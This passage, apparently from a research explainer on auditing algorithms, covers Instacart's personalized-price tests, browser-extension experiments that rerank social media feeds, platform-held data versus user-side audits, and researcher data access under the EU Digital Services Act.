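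Instacart's patents are one reason for continued suspicion. Gardner and Gedye (2026) point out in *Same Cart Different Price* that the patents describe sorting customers by age, income and purchase history. Instacart answered that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. They show that the company has thought of sorting customers this way, but they don't show whether it did so in September 2025. Duplicate accounts like those in the 2014 study would have provided better evidence.

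### Would a family pay $1,200 more?

The study's most quoted figure is based on Instacart's estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for a household of four. Seven percent of that is about $1,220. Groundwork Collaborative wrote that a household exposed to the average variation would spend "roughly an extra $1,200 per year". In WNYC's *Instacart’s AI-aided Pricing Experiments*, Derek Kravitz of Consumer Reports described it more carefully, as the swing between the low and high baskets. The figure is the difference in yearly spending between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest.

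Instacart shoppers at each store fell into a few groups, between four and eight according to Gardner and Gedye. Everyone in a group had the same price for every item, so high prices on some items did not simply cancel out low prices on others within a basket. In Saint Paul, 5 percent of shoppers were in the most expensive group. If Instacart had drawn each item's price separately, hardly anyone would have got the highest total even once. With 15 varying items, each equally likely to be cheap or expensive, the chance of all 15 being expensive is 1 in 32,768.

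The price differences could still cancel out over a year if households changed groups. Suppose a household shops once a week, spends about $335 each time, and is equally likely to get the lowest or the highest total, which are 7 percent apart. After 52 weeks, it would have paid an average of $610 more than a household that always got the lowest total. About 95 percent of such households would be within $170 of that average.

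Even $610 is not the cost of the tests, because without them nobody would have been guaranteed the lowest price. Instacart said that some test prices were above the earlier price and others below it. Crackers at the Seattle Safeway show how much the baseline matters:

| Price of crackers | Share of shoppers |
|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% |
| $4.31 | 8% |
| $4.69 | 22% |
| $4.89 | 62% |

The average price of the crackers was $4.73, 18 percent above the lowest price but 3 percent below the most common one, $4.89. If $4.89 was the normal price, shoppers paid less for crackers on average because of the test. Gardner and Gedye contrast Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price with their finding that 92 percent paid more than the lowest total. Both can be true, because the standard price need not be the lowest.

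The $1,200 gap would be realistic for two households that stayed at opposite ends of the price range all year and bought all their groceries from stores running such tests. Instacart said the tests were short-term, which would make this unlikely, but the study collected each shopper's prices only once, so it could not confirm how long the differences lasted. The figure is much too high as an estimate of what a typical family lost.

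Albrecht argues that random prices can benefit shoppers compared with a fixed price equal to their average, because people buy more when the price is low and less when it is high. This assumes that the average stays the same, but retailers run tests to find more profitable prices, and Instacart advertised that its software could increase the profit on additional sales by 2 to 5 percent. The larger cost to families might come from the prices that stores set after a test, which the study did not measure.

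### After the study

The researchers published their findings on 9 December 2025. Instacart first defended the tests, then ended all item price tests on 22 December. Instacart said two families shopping at the same time from the same store would now "see the same prices". It had already stopped its tests at Target, where it had set the markup itself.

Government officials asked for records that the volunteers could not see. In January 2026, New York's attorney general requested details of Instacart's agreements with 14 retailers and brands, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Instacart* (5 March 2026), the chairman asked for documents on how customer data affected prices. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC in December 2025 concerned delivery fees and subscriptions,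 not the price tests.

In August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy of acting against companies that personalize prices without adequate disclosure. It acknowledged that Congress had not given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances, as InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) notes. In October, it ordered Instacart, Target, Walmart, Uber and five other companies to explain what data and tools they use to set prices. The companies have 45 days after receiving the orders to respond, and the FTC has given no date for its findings, according to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

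In its 2026 pricing principles, Instacart promises never to use personal information to set item prices, but says it will keep offering personalized coupons. If Paul gets a $1 coupon because of his shopping history and Ines does not, they pay different amounts for eggs with the same listed price. A repeat of the 2025 study would need to record coupons as well as prices, and to recruit people who have used their accounts long enough to receive personalized ones.

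## Can researchers change a feed from the user's side and measure the effect?

Two of the extensions already described, one that hid Google's AI summaries and one that swapped people's ads, changed what participants saw instead of only recording it. Researchers can do the same to a feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, give a practical guide. If Ines took part in such a study on X, it would work roughly like this:

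1. Ines opens her feed, and X's server sends about 35 posts. The extension intercepts them before they appear.
2. The extension sends the posts to the researchers' server, where a model scores each one, for instance for hostility.
3. The server moves posts up or down, and may remove some or insert others.
4. The extension replaces X's list with the new one, and the page displays it as usual.
5. The extension records what Ines sees and does. It may also insert a survey question between two posts.

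Because X sends later posts ahead of time, Ines waits only when she first opens the feed. In the team's experiment with 1,256 X users, the wait averaged about three seconds, and only 24 people mentioned it. The control group's posts should go through the same process and come back in their original order, so that the two groups differ in the order of their posts but not in how long they wait.

Researchers can measure the effect of changing a feed by randomly choosing which participants' feeds to change. In a large enough study, the changed and unchanged groups will then have similar proportions of heavy users, strong partisans and people who follow left-wing pages. The groups will also be similar in ways nobody measured, which weighting and statistical controls can't guarantee. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the change to the feed caused the difference. The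 effect may still be different for people unlike the participants.

### Do YouTube's buttons work?

Researchers can also randomize what a user's click does. In 2022, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* tested whether YouTube viewers can get rid of videos they don't want. The RegretsReporter extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, and Mozilla randomly divided volunteers into six groups. In four of them, clicking the button sent YouTube one of its own signals, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". In the fifth, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no added button, which let Mozilla test whether the button's convenience led people to give more feedback.

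People tend to reject a topic when their recommendations are full of it, and the topic might have become less common anyway. Without the group that had the fake button, Mozilla could have mistaken such a decline for an effect of the real button.

Mozilla's study had 22,722 participants and covered about 568 million videos. The researchers reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. They counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the participant had rejected.

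| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The buttons worked, but weakly. For every 100 unwanted recommendations in the group with the fake button, there were still 57 in the group with the most effective one. Mozilla's test was a harsh measure of "Don't recommend channel", which offers to remove one channel, because it also counted a similar video from a different channel as a failure. The low figure for "Not interested" is more damaging, since a viewer who clicks it would reasonably expect fewer videos of that kind.

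### Switching the algorithm on and off

Researchers can also test X's own algorithm against its chronological feed, without building a ranker. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, did this with 243 users in late 2023. For the first week, their extension only observed. It then restricted each person to one randomly chosen feed for a week and to the other for the next, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves.

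Across more than 800,000 tweets, the ranked feed contained less news than the chronological one. Its news sources were also less extreme, slightly more reliable and less in agreement with the user's politics, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People behaved differently on the two feeds, but their opinions of the platform barely changed.

A week gives people little time to change their views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They recruited Americans through YouGov, randomly assigned each to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main analysis covers 4,965 people. About 85 percent said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed. The researchers kept the others in their assigned groups because removing them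 would have undone the randomization.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The study could therefore measure what happened when people switched the algorithm on and when they switched it off. The table compares people who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed there, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
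|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The switching-off comparison had about three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain its lack of significant effects.

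Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the asymmetry. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, and less than half as many from news organizations. People who switched on the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would remain in their feeds if they later switched it off. At the end of the study, the researchers looked at what the chronological feeds of a small subgroup who ran a browser extension would have contained. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 points higher for people who had switched on the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

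The explanation is plausible, but the participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. People who had selected the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for reasons the researchers didn't measure. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. A better test would assign people to a feed when they first join X.

These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who scored only news sources. A ranked feed can show less news, from more moderate outlets, and also more posts by activists. But the persistence of follows complicates Wang and colleagues' design. Anyone who followed new accounts during the week with the ranked feed could still see those accounts' posts in a later chronological week, which would make the two feeds look more alike than they are.

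Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarization, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party. Experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election didn't find one either. But switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

### Moving hostile posts down

A more targeted experiment changes only the posts that researchers suspect of causing harm. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to check political posts on X for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. They classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of them, and such posts made up 10.6 percent of the average participant's feed. *Science* published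 the study in 2025.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. After three days without changes, the researchers altered some participants' X feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. They ran two experiments, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. The other inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

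Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Experiment | People | Change in warmth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because the survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Both intervals come close to zero. The two effects are more convincing together than either would be alone because they point in opposite directions, as predicted.

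In survey questions inside the feed, people reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw extra ones. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

The study found no significant change in how much people used X or engaged with posts, and the researchers suggest that platforms could show fewer hostile posts with little loss of engagement. The evidence for this is weak. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group. This drop of more than a third could be due to chance, but a platform would want a larger study before ignoring it.

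### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, published in March 2026, was larger and longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three entries and added two of their own. Their extension applied these five algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

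Recruitment cost more than $400,000. Over 250,000 people started a screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Only 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. The extension captured 196 million items that participants saw.

Each person got one of the five rankers or, in the control group, the platforms' normal order. "Bridging" posts have qualities such as compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning. The table shows the effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations, and on active time, in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

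| Ranker | Polarization | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves bridging posts up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Moves bridging posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
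| Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five, the polarization index fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

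Stray and colleagues describe their result as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. In the new study, the gap in warmth between the parties shrank partly because people seemed to feel cooler towards their own side.

The effect is very small but probably real, since all five rankers moved the index in the same direction, as did the earlier experiment. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and the polarization result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing that many. General trust in other people rose slightly. The study found no significant effects on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Even the ranker that added news did not improve people's knowledge of the news, and its users reported worse experiences on social media.

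For the rankers combined, Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. They conclude that a less divisive feed doesn't necessarily conflict with a platform's business. But the combined figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone, probably because of the statistical model. It compares people whose treatment began on the same date, and most of the control group had a nominal start date that matched only the bridging rankers, which began a month before the others. An average of the five rankers' separate results, weighted by group size, gives a rise on X of only about 0.13 minutes. These separate results are a better guide, and they show that the effect on use depends on both the ranker and the platform.

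### What these extensions can't reach

The extensions changed feeds only in desktop browsers. About half of the participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded about ten minutes of daily activity on the three sites. The extension therefore probably left most of what they saw unchanged, and a ranker that also worked on their phones might have had a larger effect.

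About 62 percent of participants in that study were Democrats or leaned Democratic, as were 66 percent in the 2024 experiment on X. Neither study found a clear difference by party in its effect on polarization, but such differences would be hard to detect if the effect were small. Many participants dropped out of the longer study, but they did so at similar rates in every group, which helps keep the groups comparable.

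The rankers also had few posts to choose from. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge usually collected the first 50 posts from X or Reddit and about 45 from Facebook. If X has already picked posts it predicts will provoke a reaction, even the calmest of the 50 may be fairly angry. Three of the five rankers partly avoided this by adding posts from chosen sources, but the researchers still didn't have all the posts that the platform could have shown each person.

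X may also respond by sending Paul fewer hostile posts once he stops liking them. Piccardi and colleagues point out in their guide that this can strengthen the intervention but makes its effect harder to interpret. The measured effect then includes X's response as well as the researchers' reordering.

### Changing one feed at a time

Suppose a local politician has 20,000 followers on X, and her angry posts get the most attention. An experiment moves those posts down in the feeds of Ines and nine other followers. The other 19,990 still see them as before, so she has no reason to write differently. If X made the same change for everyone, her angry posts would lose much of their audience, and she might write calmer ones.

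Comparing individuals works best when one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, but people on a social network often influence each other. A less hostile feed might lead Ines to share fewer hostile posts with Paul. If Paul is in the control group, his feed would then improve a little too, and the difference between them would understate the effect of the change.

Researchers who work with a platform can reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same feed. Researchers who use an extension can't easily do this, because most people in each cluster would need to install it.

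Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months, so their study probably captured its lasting effect. That may be true of readers, but people who write posts had no reason to adjust. The researchers expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did. The reduction could also be smaller than they hope if people learned to express the same hostility in words that the model rates as compassionate.

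### Experiments on open platforms

On some newer social networks, outsiders can build parts of the service. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can use this to run experiments. Its main example is Bluesky, which runs on the AT Protocol, a set of public rules for exchanging posts and account data. Because these rules are separate from the app, other people can write apps, feeds and moderation services for the same network.

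For instance, a researcher can run a custom feed on Bluesky. When a participant opens it, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the researcher's server and displays them in that order. The server can randomly assign each participant to one of several rankings. Because Bluesky posts are public, the server can choose from far more than the few dozen posts that a browser extension intercepts. The feed also works in the phone app, and a redesign of Bluesky's page won't break it.

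Condom-Tibau and colleagues report that early projects have tested alternative feeds during major political events and modified apps to reduce emotional manipulation. In principle, researchers could also give a whole community the same feed and see whether its members start to write differently. They would have to persuade most of the community to use it, since members can switch feeds at any time.

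Researchers can use a custom feed on Bluesky to study how people respond to a new ranking, but not to learn what Facebook's or TikTok's current ranking does. Bluesky's users also chose a smaller network and may react differently from people on the larger ones. To study the closed platforms, outsiders still depend mainly on extensions and the settings platforms offer their users.

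## What can platform-held data show that users' screens cannot?

Ines and Paul still don't know why the council election fills her Facebook feed and barely appears in his. Someone at Meta with the right records could probably find out. They would first check whether Paul was in a test group for a new ranking formula, then follow the 100 election posts in his inventory through each stage. Suppose the lightweight model kept 500 posts, including 50 about the election, so their share stayed at 10 percent, but the final ranking put only 2 in his first 50. Their share would then have fallen at the final ranking. The records might also show that Facebook estimated a 1 percent chance that Paul would comment on such a post and a 6 percent chance that Ines would.

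The table compares the two sources, assuming that the company has kept its records and gives researchers full access to them.

| Question | Platform-held data | User-side audit |
|---|---|---|
| What could Ines have seen? | The full inventory | Some posts from accounts she follows |
| Why did a post rank third? | Its score and the predictions behind it | Inference from changing one thing at a time |
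| How many people saw it? | A count across all users | An estimate that depends on who joined |
| Did anyone see a rare item? | A search of all records | A small panel will often miss it |
| What did she see on her phone? | App and browser together | Only what a phone tool or export covers |
| What did last year's version do? | Old records, perhaps the old model | Only recordings from that time |
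| What if everyone's feed changed? | Tests on whole clusters of users | Tests on scattered individuals |
| What did she see on other sites? | Little | Whatever the tool covers |
| What did she think of it? | A guess from her clicks | Her own answer |

Even a score is only a partial explanation, because it depends on thousands of signals. Meta's staff might have to change some of them and rerun the model to learn which ones mattered for Paul.

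The clearest advantage of platform-held data is that it can include the inventory, meaning all the posts a user could have seen. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration with Meta, used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news in people's inventories with what they saw and what they engaged with. Liberal and conservative audiences were already far apart in the inventory, and further apart at each later step. Recording only users' screens would have revealed the separation in the feed, but not how much of it existed before Facebook ranked the posts.

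### How a panel misses rare exposures

Suppose 1 user in 1,000 sees a particular scam advertisement. The chance that nobody in a random panel of *n* people sees it is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If an ad reaches one in 1,000 users, a random panel of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of missing it.

Researchers whose panel never sees the ad can use the formula to calculate how common it could still be. The usual 95 percent upper bound is how common the ad would have to be for a panel of size *n* to miss it only 5 percent of the time. This is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

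| Panel size | Chance of missing an item that 1 in 1,000 users see | Highest plausible rate if nobody sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 30 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 | 0.3 in 1,000 |

These figures assume that the panel records everything. If a browser extension has only a one-in-three chance of recording the ad because people mostly use their phones, a panel of 1,000 has a 72% chance of missing it.

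Measuring how common the ad is takes many more people than finding it once. If 3 people in a panel of 3,000 see it, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Comparing groups takes even more people. If 2 in 1,000 men and 1 in 1,000 women see the ad, a study needs about 23,500 people of each sex for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No panel described so far is close to that size for a single platform's feed, but the platform could count how many men and women saw the ad.

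A platform can count only what it can identify, though. Facebook had records of every ad it ran in 2020 and still missed most of the undeclared political ones. A volunteer may notice a kind of scam that nobody at the company has thought to search for.

Researchers can also recruit from groups where they expect the problem. If 1 in 20 people in a group see the ad, recruiting 60 of its members gives a 95 percent chance that at least one of them sees it.

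### Twitter's control group of nearly two million

*Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) relied on access that a panel cannot replace. It used an experiment that Twitter had been running since 2016, when the company introduced its personalized feed and randomly chose 1 percent of users worldwide to stay on the chronological one. By 2020, this control group had nearly two million daily active accounts.

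The researchers compared the reach of tweets by elected legislators in the two kinds of feed between April and August 2020. In six of the seven countries, all but Germany, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Britain, ranking amplified Conservative tweets by 176 percent and Labour tweets by 112 percent. They found no evidence that ranking favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

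By comparison, the French audit of Twitter, which used a related formula, had 33 centre-right participants and too few on the far right to report. Twitter's experiment covered phones as well as computers. Its control group had also spent years with the chronological feed, long enough for people to change whom they followed. A comparison of two views on the same afternoon can't capture such changes.

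Even with access to platform data, the study couldn't identify why the right gained more. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023) point out in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* that other factors could have affected how many times Twitter displayed each tweet. Right-wing politicians may have written tweets that drew more replies. In the simulation built from French volunteers' data, a ranking with no rule about parties still gave far-right politicians a large boost, which shows that this explanation is possible.

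The control group wasn't isolated from ranking either, since its members read tweets by people who used the ranked feed and perhaps wrote with it in mind. The experiment measured how ranking affected readers when nearly everyone on Twitter had it, so it can't show what Twitter would have been like without ranking.

### The 2020 election studies and their critics

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to work with outside academics on a set of studies, including the one on political news. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the best-known experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months from late September, with more than 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

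People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers detected no change in polarization, political knowledge or other attitudes. In a second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 users. They also detected no change in the political attitudes they measured.

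The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, drew from them. He presented the results as further evidence that the platforms' features alone do not cause harmful polarization. But the experiments changed the feeds of people who had used Facebook for years, in the last weeks of a campaign, when most voters had made up their minds. They also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, although Meta could have changed the feeds of whole clusters of connected users.

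The second dispute is about what the control group saw. Around the election, Facebook took emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, including temporary changes to its ranking. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that these measures reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed during the experiment. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

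The randomization was sound, so the comparison remains valid for those three months, and Guess and colleagues had cautioned that their results might not apply at other times. But the criticism is serious for anyone who cites the finding on untrustworthy sources as a fact about Facebook's algorithm in general. It weakens the finding on polarization less, because the two feeds differed in many other ways and attitudes still didn't change.

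The third argument was about Meta's role. Its employees handled the raw data, while the academics had final control over the papers' content and took no pay from Meta. Michael Wagner, a political communication researcher who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. Yet in *Independence by permission* (2023), he concluded that the project should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics depended on Meta to tell them what data existed and what questions they could use it to study. He found no sign that Meta had distorted any results. The weakness is in the choice of questions, which readers can't check from the statistics.

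### What research APIs leave out

Most researchers never get access like this and have to use a research API. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, tested how well two of these APIs match what users see:

1. Sock puppets interested in politics browsed TikTok's "For You" feed before the 2024 US election and Instagram's "Explore" feed before the German election of February 2025.
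2. Software saved everything that the platforms sent to the puppets' browsers, over 4,000 posts in all.
3. The researchers compared these recordings with what the TikTok Research API and the Meta Content Library made available.

Researchers could access about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts. For those posts, the APIs supplied 17 percent of the metadata (the labelled fields that accompany a post) on TikTok and 42 percent on Instagram.

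The Instagram figure comes from a rule that Meta has since relaxed. The Content Library gave full access only to posts from accounts above a certain size, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of the puppet's posts each version of the rule would exclude:

| Minimum number of followers | Introduced | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Original rule | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
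| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

Going by these dates, the cutoff had already dropped to 1,000 when the Instagram puppet started browsing in January 2025, so "half of Instagram is missing" poorly describes what researchers get today. The table still shows how much a company can change the results of outside research by altering one number.

On TikTok, much of the loss came from posts that had disappeared. On 17 February 2025, at least three months after the puppet had seen the posts, the researchers found that 17.7 percent were gone, and by 4 March 23.3 percent were. Users had deleted some or made them private, and TikTok had removed others. Between a third and two fifths of the missing posts had been played more than 100,000 times. Researchers studying harmful videos need these missing posts most. Even those who downloaded a post through the API must delete it once the platform withdraws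 it.

Stories and live broadcasts were missing altogether, because most of them vanish before the API's delay has passed.

The metadata percentages are less informative than they look. The TikTok figure is another team's count from July 2023, and the Instagram figure comes from a single post, for which a user's browser received 236 fields and the official research API returned 100. Many fields may be trivial, but others would help an auditor a great deal, because their names suggest that Instagram had attached a warning, made the post harder to share or detected AI-generated content.

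### The error in Facebook's data

Platform-held data can also be wrong. In September 2021, Alba reported in The New York Times (*Facebook Sent Flawed Data to Misinformation Researchers*) that a large dataset on the links people saw and shared had left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings Facebook could not detect from their activity. Facebook apologized and called the omission a technical error, but researchers had already spent months or years on the data.

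The people missing from the dataset were probably less interested in politics. If the included half see an average of 80 political links a month and the other half see 20, the true average is 50, but the dataset gives 80 no matter how many people it covers. Researchers expect this selection bias in a panel of volunteers, but it works the same way in platform data.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with figures in Facebook's published report on widely viewed content. Facebook had supplied the dataset only as totals with random noise added to protect privacy, so nobody could check which individuals were missing.

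### What the platform never records

Even complete and correct platform records would leave some questions unanswered. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, gives the example of a log in which a user receives a series of videos about body image at 11 p.m. The log doesn't show whether the user went looking for them or felt worse afterwards. She proposes sending people short, frequent questionnaires during everyday use and combining the answers with the platform's data.

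The user's side is the better source for questions about what people think of their feeds or about a person's whole day online. Twitter's engagement data suggested that people wanted the ranked feed, but users' answers cast doubt on this when Milli and colleagues asked about its political posts. Robertson and colleagues could compare Google's results with news that people reached by other routes, which no single company's records would cover.

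Self-reports have the same problems of memory and reactivity, and on their own they can't show that a video caused the distress. They provide the strongest evidence in an experiment that also changes what people see.

### Where access under Article 40 stands

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to give researchers access to platform-held data even when a company would rather not share it. It applies to services with at least 45 million users in the European Union. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of these services, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

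The article gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under paragraph 12, they apply to the platform for data that are already public, usually through a research API. Paragraph 4 covers data that are not public. The Weizenbaum Institute lists personalized recommendation histories and internal documents as examples, and *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) adds exposure logs and moderation records. These nonpublic records could explain Paul's feed.

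For non-public data, a regulator decides instead of the platform:

1. Researchers first consider whether public data would be enough, as the Irish regulator requires in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.
2. They apply to the regulator in their own country or in the one where the platform is based. The second makes the decision. For 15 of the 25 services on the list in 2025, that was Ireland, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025).
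3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. It can withdraw access later, as the law firm Matheson explains in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

The portal for these applications opened on 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS told a conference in Hamburg on 16 September that regulators had not yet approved any. Nearly a year after it opened, the route had therefore produced no datasets or findings.

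*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes their team's failed application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. The team applied on the first day, and in February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. For instance, the team had not justified the data and time periods well enough, and the documents proving their university positions were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and say they applied too early, before the regulators had published guidance. Their case shows that the procedure is demanding, but it does not yet show that researchers cannot get useful data.

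Researchers have had more success applying for public data. In July 2026, WIRED reported that a German project had tracked 46 applications, of which 20 had succeeded and 14 had failed. (The story, which toolongdidntread reposted as *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, blames TikTok for refusing Iamnitchi's team, but the regulator made that decision.) TikTok approved 11 of 13 applications, while X rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report their cases voluntarily, and the project's coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher. The tracker covers only a small share of applications, since TikTok alone said it had approved 130 from the EU in the second half of 2025.

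The Commission has fined a platform over researcher access once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access to public data. X appealed in February, according to WIRED. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to screen applicants properly, answer them faster and charge them nothing, although a board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate". X has six months to carry out the plan (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*).

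In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok gave researchers too little access to public data. Meta has since made binding commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation. These commitments, set out in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026), do not cover researcher access.

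### Audits that use both sources

Researchers may not need the platform's raw records to answer some questions. Imana and colleagues propose that platforms let approved auditors query the models that predict how relevant an item is to a user. For the bus company's job ad, an audit would work like this:

1. The auditor gives the platform the ad and a list of men and women who are qualified for the job. The auditor knows their sex, but the platform doesn't need to.
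2. The platform's model scores the ad for each person.
3. The platform adds random noise to the scores and returns their distribution.
4. The auditor tests whether the model treats qualified men and women alike.

The noise follows a rule called differential privacy, which limits how much the result can depend on any one person. The auditor learns little about any individual and nothing about the model's code, but the random errors largely average out over a big group. Imana and colleagues calculate that this kind of audit needs about four times as many people as one without noise, and at most 6.34 times as many. If an audit without noise needs 1,000 people, one with noise needs around 4,000, which is still a small number for a company with millions of users.

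Time spent online and competing bids complicate outside audits of ad delivery, but they don't affect a score that the model calculates on request. Because the scores leave out these factors, they don't show who finally saw the ad. The proposal has not been implemented, and it relies on the platform to run the same model for the auditor as for its users.

Researchers could test that reliance with a panel. They would ask participants for permission to obtain the platform's records of their feeds, then compare these with recordings of their screens. If a post appears only in the records, it may have reached a phone that the researchers didn't track, or the participant may never have scrolled to it. A post that was recorded on screen but is missing from the records is more troubling, because the platform displayed it and left it out of the data.

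Suppose a panel records 10,000 posts and finds 9,700 of them in the platform's dataset. That looks reassuring until the researchers divide them up:

| Posts on participants' screens | Recorded | Missing from the dataset | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still online | 9,600 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Later removed by the platform | 400 | 280 | 70% |

The dataset would be nearly useless for studying posts that broke the rules, though it would be fine for studying ordinary ones. A panel can reveal a gap like this without representing all users, but a skewed panel could miss gaps that affect other people.

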